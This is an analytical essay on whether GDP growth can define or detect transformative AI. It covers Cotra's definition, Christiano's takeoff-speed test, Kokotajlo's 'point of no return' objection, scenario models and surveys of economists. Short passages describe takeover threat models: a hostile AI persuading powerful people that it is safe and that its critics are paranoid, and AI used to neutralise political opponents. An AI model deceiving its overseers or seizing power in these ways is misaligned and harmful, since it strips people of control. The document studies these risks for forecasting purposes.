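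## GDP growth as a test for transformative AI

Trammell, Erdil and Besiroglu treat faster growth as a possible effect of advanced AI. Other researchers have used growth to define the AI they are forecasting, or to measure how suddenly it arrives. Under such definitions, a shift in expenditure weights could change whether AI counts as transformative, even if what AI does stayed the same.

### How growth entered the definitions

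In 2020 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI with an impact as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. World output grew by roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and 1% a year after 1850, so she defined transformative AI as software that causes a tenfold acceleration in the growth of the world economy. Today that would mean growth of about 30% a year. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*, she explains that the term is meant to be relatively agnostic about the form AI takes. Output suits that purpose because it adds up AI's effects across all industries, whether they come from one system or thousands.

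Cotra defines transformative AI by the growth the software would cause if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Transformative AI in her sense could therefore exist while laws or slow adoption kept actual growth at 3%.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used output to measure the speed of the transition to transformative AI, or "takeoff". His 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Christiano expected very powerful AI to arrive years before incredibly powerful AI, and to raise growth to perhaps 50% in the meantime. He also thought output was a good indicator of other effects, including large military advantages. His test became part of a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a more sudden change.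 According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

A question on the forecasting website Metaculus uses Christiano's test. But *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that gradual AI progress could still count as a fast takeoff, because AI hardly affects total output until it is a large part of the economy. Suppose AI initially produces 1% of world output and its output grows at a constant rate, while everything else grows by 3% a year and prices don't change. If AI's output triples every year, the first four-year doubling ends after 4.1 years and the first one-year doubling begins after 4.3, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow. If AI's output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins after 2.9 years, before the four-year doubling ends, so the takeoff counts as fast.

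The test is also demanding for anyone who expects powerful AI soon. If the first one-year doubling begins in January 2031, a slow takeoff requires world growth to average 19% a year for four years, starting by January 2027.

Some definitions of transformative AI don't refer to growth. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on Cold Takes, defines it as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future" and concentrates on systems that could automate nearly all the human work needed to advance science and technology. This definition is closer to what most people care about, but it is much harder to tell when it has been met.

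### Kokotajlo's objection about timing

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that people worried about AI risk should care most about the "point of no return", when humans lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, rather than about GDP growth. Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and faster growth, but the two might depend on different AI abilities and take different amounts of time to follow from them. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return will probably come before growth reaches 9% a year, his threshold for a noticeable rise.

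He gives several reasons. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheap enough to replace workers in many jobs, but a single system that cost a million dollars a day could be worth running as the power behind a political faction. Companies need years to design products, test them and build factories. Conquest can be faster, and Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI hostile to human interests might only need to persuade powerful people that it was safe and that its critics were paranoid. Governments could also keep their best AI for themselves, so that it never reached the market.

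Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. He accepts that the analogy is loose. It shows that power can change hands without a rise in growth. But ships and guns did not do the ordinary work of farms and workshops, whereas AI good enough to win political power would probably be useful in many businesses too.

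According to Kokotajlo, Christiano disagreed, replying that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy a new system and raise growth in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. This is a good reply for software that people can start using in an afternoon, but a weaker one where AI's effects depend on new factories or regulatory approval. Matthew Barnett, another AI forecaster, supported Kokotajlo's side with evidence from economists who study technologies such as steam engines and computers. They find that the cost of reorganising work around such technologies can lower output at first.

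Another objection is that AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so growth should accelerate somewhat before a catastrophe. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require AI to automate something like 30% of human tasks. He thinks that by then AI could easily have learned enough to bring about at least one kind of point of no return. This seems possible, but the 30% is a guess, and nobody knows which tasks matter most for taking power.

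Kokotajlo agrees that the market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better signal than world output. Investors can bid up a company's shares before it has sold anything, as a reader of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also suggested. But share prices reflect expected profits, so an AI that investors expect to be seized by a government or given away could be very powerful without making anyone's shares valuable.

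### Timing and index numbers

Kokotajlo's objection would stand even if statisticians had a perfect index. In one of his scenarios, a government builds an AI as capable as a human that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is far too expensive to replace workers, but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. The economy has not yet produced much more of anything, so statisticians would correctly measure low growth whether they used old, new or chained prices.

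The objection about index numbers concerns an economy that already produces far more of some things. Suppose again that AI is 1% of world output and its quantity quadruples every year, but its price now falls as fast as its quantity rises. AI's share of spending stays at 1%, and chained world output grows by about 4.4% a year. World output never doubles within four years, let alone one, so Christiano's test would classify the takeoff as neither slow nor fast.

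The two objections call for different remedies. If expenditure weights hide a boom, counting chips, robots or kilowatt-hours would reveal it. Those counts would not detect one dangerous system in a government laboratory, which requires tests of what AI can do. Such tests show little about how much an economy produces.

Regulation can delay growth as well. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short forum post, discusses the view that governments will stop AI from transforming housing or medicine unless the AI is politically revolutionary. Strong AI might then exist for years while growth stayed ordinary. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a similar view from Yudkowsky, who expects growth to stay at 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone.

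### Growth scenarios for 2026–2030

Recent economic work treats GDP mainly as an outcome to forecast. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's institute, models the American economy up to the start of 2030. In the model, AI can take over or assist with cognitive work, displaced workers look for other jobs, and the economy needs time to add capital. The three scenarios differ in how much work AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it helps and how hard it is for displaced workers to find new jobs.

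| At the start of 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI has affected | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP relative to a path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
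| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also report growth in logarithms, so 15.4% corresponds to 16.7% as an ordinary percentage.

Even extreme change would fall short of the usual growth thresholds for calling AI transformative. Growth of 16.7% is below the 19% needed for a four-year doubling and well below 30%. Yet AI would be doing almost half of today's cognitive work. Unemployment would be 11.9%, higher than its annual peaks of slightly under 10% after the global financial crisis and about 8% in the Covid-19 recession.

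In these scenarios, growth passes the 9% mark in Kokotajlo's guess somewhere between substantial and extreme change, when AI has affected between 12% and 30% of tasks. If the model is roughly right, the point of no return comes before growth that fast only if AI acquires the dangerous abilities before it affects about a fifth of all tasks.

The model allows for some changes in weights. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so a task that AI makes cheaper takes a smaller share of spending. But all tasks go into a single final product, so people can't shift their spending to new goods. Suppose extreme change raises output of existing goods by 15.4% a year, but people now spend half their money on new services whose output grows by 2% a year. Measured growth would be 8.7%, although AI would be just as capable and existing industries would be growing just as fast.

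The model also omits factors that could raise measured growth. It has no rapid progress in robotics, and it treats computing equipment like any other capital. If the output of chips and machines doubled every year while investment kept its share of GDP, that alone could add more than ten percentage points to growth. Korinek and colleagues also leave out what AI does for people at home, such as answering a medical question or planning a trip, but GDP doesn't count most of this either.

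### Surveys of economists and forecasters

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title (2026). The median forecast in every group was annual GDP growth of 2.5%, compared with 1.7% to 2.0% in typical official and private forecasts.

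Respondents also gave forecasts for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses humans in most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In this scenario, research that used to take years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as humans are today. Even so, the economists' median forecast for growth by 2050 was only 3.5% a year.

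Economists could give the same 3.5% forecast while imagining very different economies. One might expect laws and habits to keep most robots out of homes and factories, while another might expect robots everywhere but most spending to go to things whose quantity hardly grows. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Asking the same experts to forecast electricity use and the number of working robots would show how much they disagree about production and how much about the spending weights in GDP.

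Growth forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities, its use and its effects on work, but not about growth. When they put each person's answers into their model, median growth in 2030 was 5.3%, about twice what the public predicted when an earlier survey asked about growth directly. The surveys were at least five months apart, and only 3,259 people in the later one answered every question the calculation needed. Still, a gap this large suggests that people either don't connect their beliefs about AI with growth or expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

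### Which measure suits which question

People who ask about GDP growth usually want to know something else, such as how well people live, how much a country could build, how well it could fight, how quickly AI is changing work, or when a new policy should start. No single number is enough to judge all of these.

Household consumption measures living standards better than GDP does because it leaves out machines that only make more machines. Who receives the income also matters. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher than without AI but total labour income is almost the same, so nearly the whole gain goes to owners of capital, and a family that lives on wages might see little of it. But consumption has the same weighting problems as GDP, so Trammell and Jones turn to what people would pay to reduce their risk of death.

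Industrial and military power depend more on physical capacity. Riedel, who debated new goods with Trammell, suggests measuring things like energy use directly if one cares about them. A kilowatt-hour is the same in every year, so energy use can be added up without using prices. It would also be hard to keep flat in an economy whose factories doubled every year or two. However, energy use can miss gains in efficiency. Better chips could give a country more computing power while its energy use fell, just as compact fluorescents give the same light as filament bulbs for much less electricity.

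The output of machines and chips is closer than real GDP to what an army or an industry can use. Counting works well for one standard product, such as a particular model of robot. But a total for drones, lathes and processors needs weights, and if those weights are prices, the total has the same index problem as real GDP. Raw counts also miss improvements in quality, and they may include many machines that a country can't supply or repair.

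The share of tasks that AI could take over is a more direct measure of the speed of change than GDP growth. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI research, Tom Davidson considers timing the takeoff by how long GDP growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%. He notes that growth is easy to measure, but that AI's abilities could increase very rapidly while bottlenecks delay or limit their effect on GDP. He therefore measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms would find the change profitable and could make it within a year if they prioritized it. His median estimate is three years, with a 10% chance of four months or less and a 10% chance of 20 years or more.

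Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. This fixed base causes less trouble than one in GDP because the total can't exceed 100%, and a task that becomes a million times cheaper still counts only once. But the weights go out of date, and by the time AI has automated most of 2020's tasks, the last few per cent might take up most of the spending. Open Philanthropy's report also acknowledges that the share is hard to measure, that new tasks keep appearing, and that the cost of AI matters. The forum post on regulation asks which measure would have shown computers replacing typists. Counts of workers in each occupation would have, but only after typists had begun to lose their jobs.

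Policies with different purposes need different triggers. Trammell gives the example of a basic income that starts to rise only if capital's share of income passes 80%. People who expect mass automation and people who doubt it might both agree to that in advance. But in the extreme scenario, capital's share reaches only 55%, so the payments would not have started to rise even with 12% of workers unemployed. Even with the same AI, the share ranges from 51% to 59% depending on how easily the economy can add capital. Unemployment or wages would be better triggers for helping displaced workers. None of these triggers would help prevent a catastrophe, and a safety law would do better to take effect when AI passes a test of dangerous abilities.

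### Why old prices are not the remedy

Wentworth suggested that GDP at 1960 prices shows how strange today's world would look to someone from 1960. This measure keeps full weight on goods that have since become cheap. But Trammell points out that GDP at fixed prices can grow enormously without the world looking strange. Suppose caviar becomes very cheap and someone invents a car that runs on it. If each car burns a kilogram a day, and caviar costs $1,000 per kilogram today, then every car adds $365,000 a year to GDP at today's prices, even though drivers make the same journeys as before.

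Riedel gives a more realistic case. If a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949 and factories now make nearly a sextillion (10²¹) a year, a year's output is worth almost 10²⁴ dollars at 1949 prices, roughly ten billion times world output. This figure depends almost entirely on one good, and the calculation still lacks prices for everything invented after 1949.

One could instead ask how many copies of today's output a future economy could afford, but this has the opposite problem, because the answer eventually depends on the slowest-improving good. Neither calculation would address Kokotajlo's objection, since GDP cannot count output that does not yet exist, whatever prices are used.

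### High and low readings

If world output grew by 20% a year for several years, AI would be the most likely cause. The fastest sustained growth so far, about 10% a year, came in East Asian countries that were catching up with richer ones, and the world as a whole has no richer economy to catch up with. Kokotajlo considers space mining, fusion power and 3D printing as other possible causes, but thinks it very unlikely that any of them could produce such growth within 20 years. Such growth would also show that people, firms or governments were spending a substantial part of their money on whatever was growing fast. It would not show that most people were better off, because the added output could be largely machines. The growth might also come too late to serve as a warning.

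Low growth is much harder to interpret. AI may be weak, or it may be strong but little used. Slow tasks may be holding back production, or people may be spending more on goods whose output grows slowly. Yudkowsky forecasts 5% growth until a catastrophe, while the substantial scenario has nearly the same growth, 5.4%, but its main worries are wages and jobs.

Physical data, such as electricity use and the output of chips and machines, can help show whether GDP growth is missing a transformation. If these quantities grow no faster than usual, there is no hidden boom in production, though a powerful AI that few people use could still exist. If they soar while GDP growth stays modest, AI is already changing what the economy can make.

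High GDP growth is therefore stronger evidence for transformative AI than low growth is against it. Suppose world growth would exceed 10% in half of all cases with transformative AI and in 1% of cases without it. For someone who starts with even odds, growth above 10% raises the probability of transformative AI to 98%, while lower growth reduces it only to about 34%.
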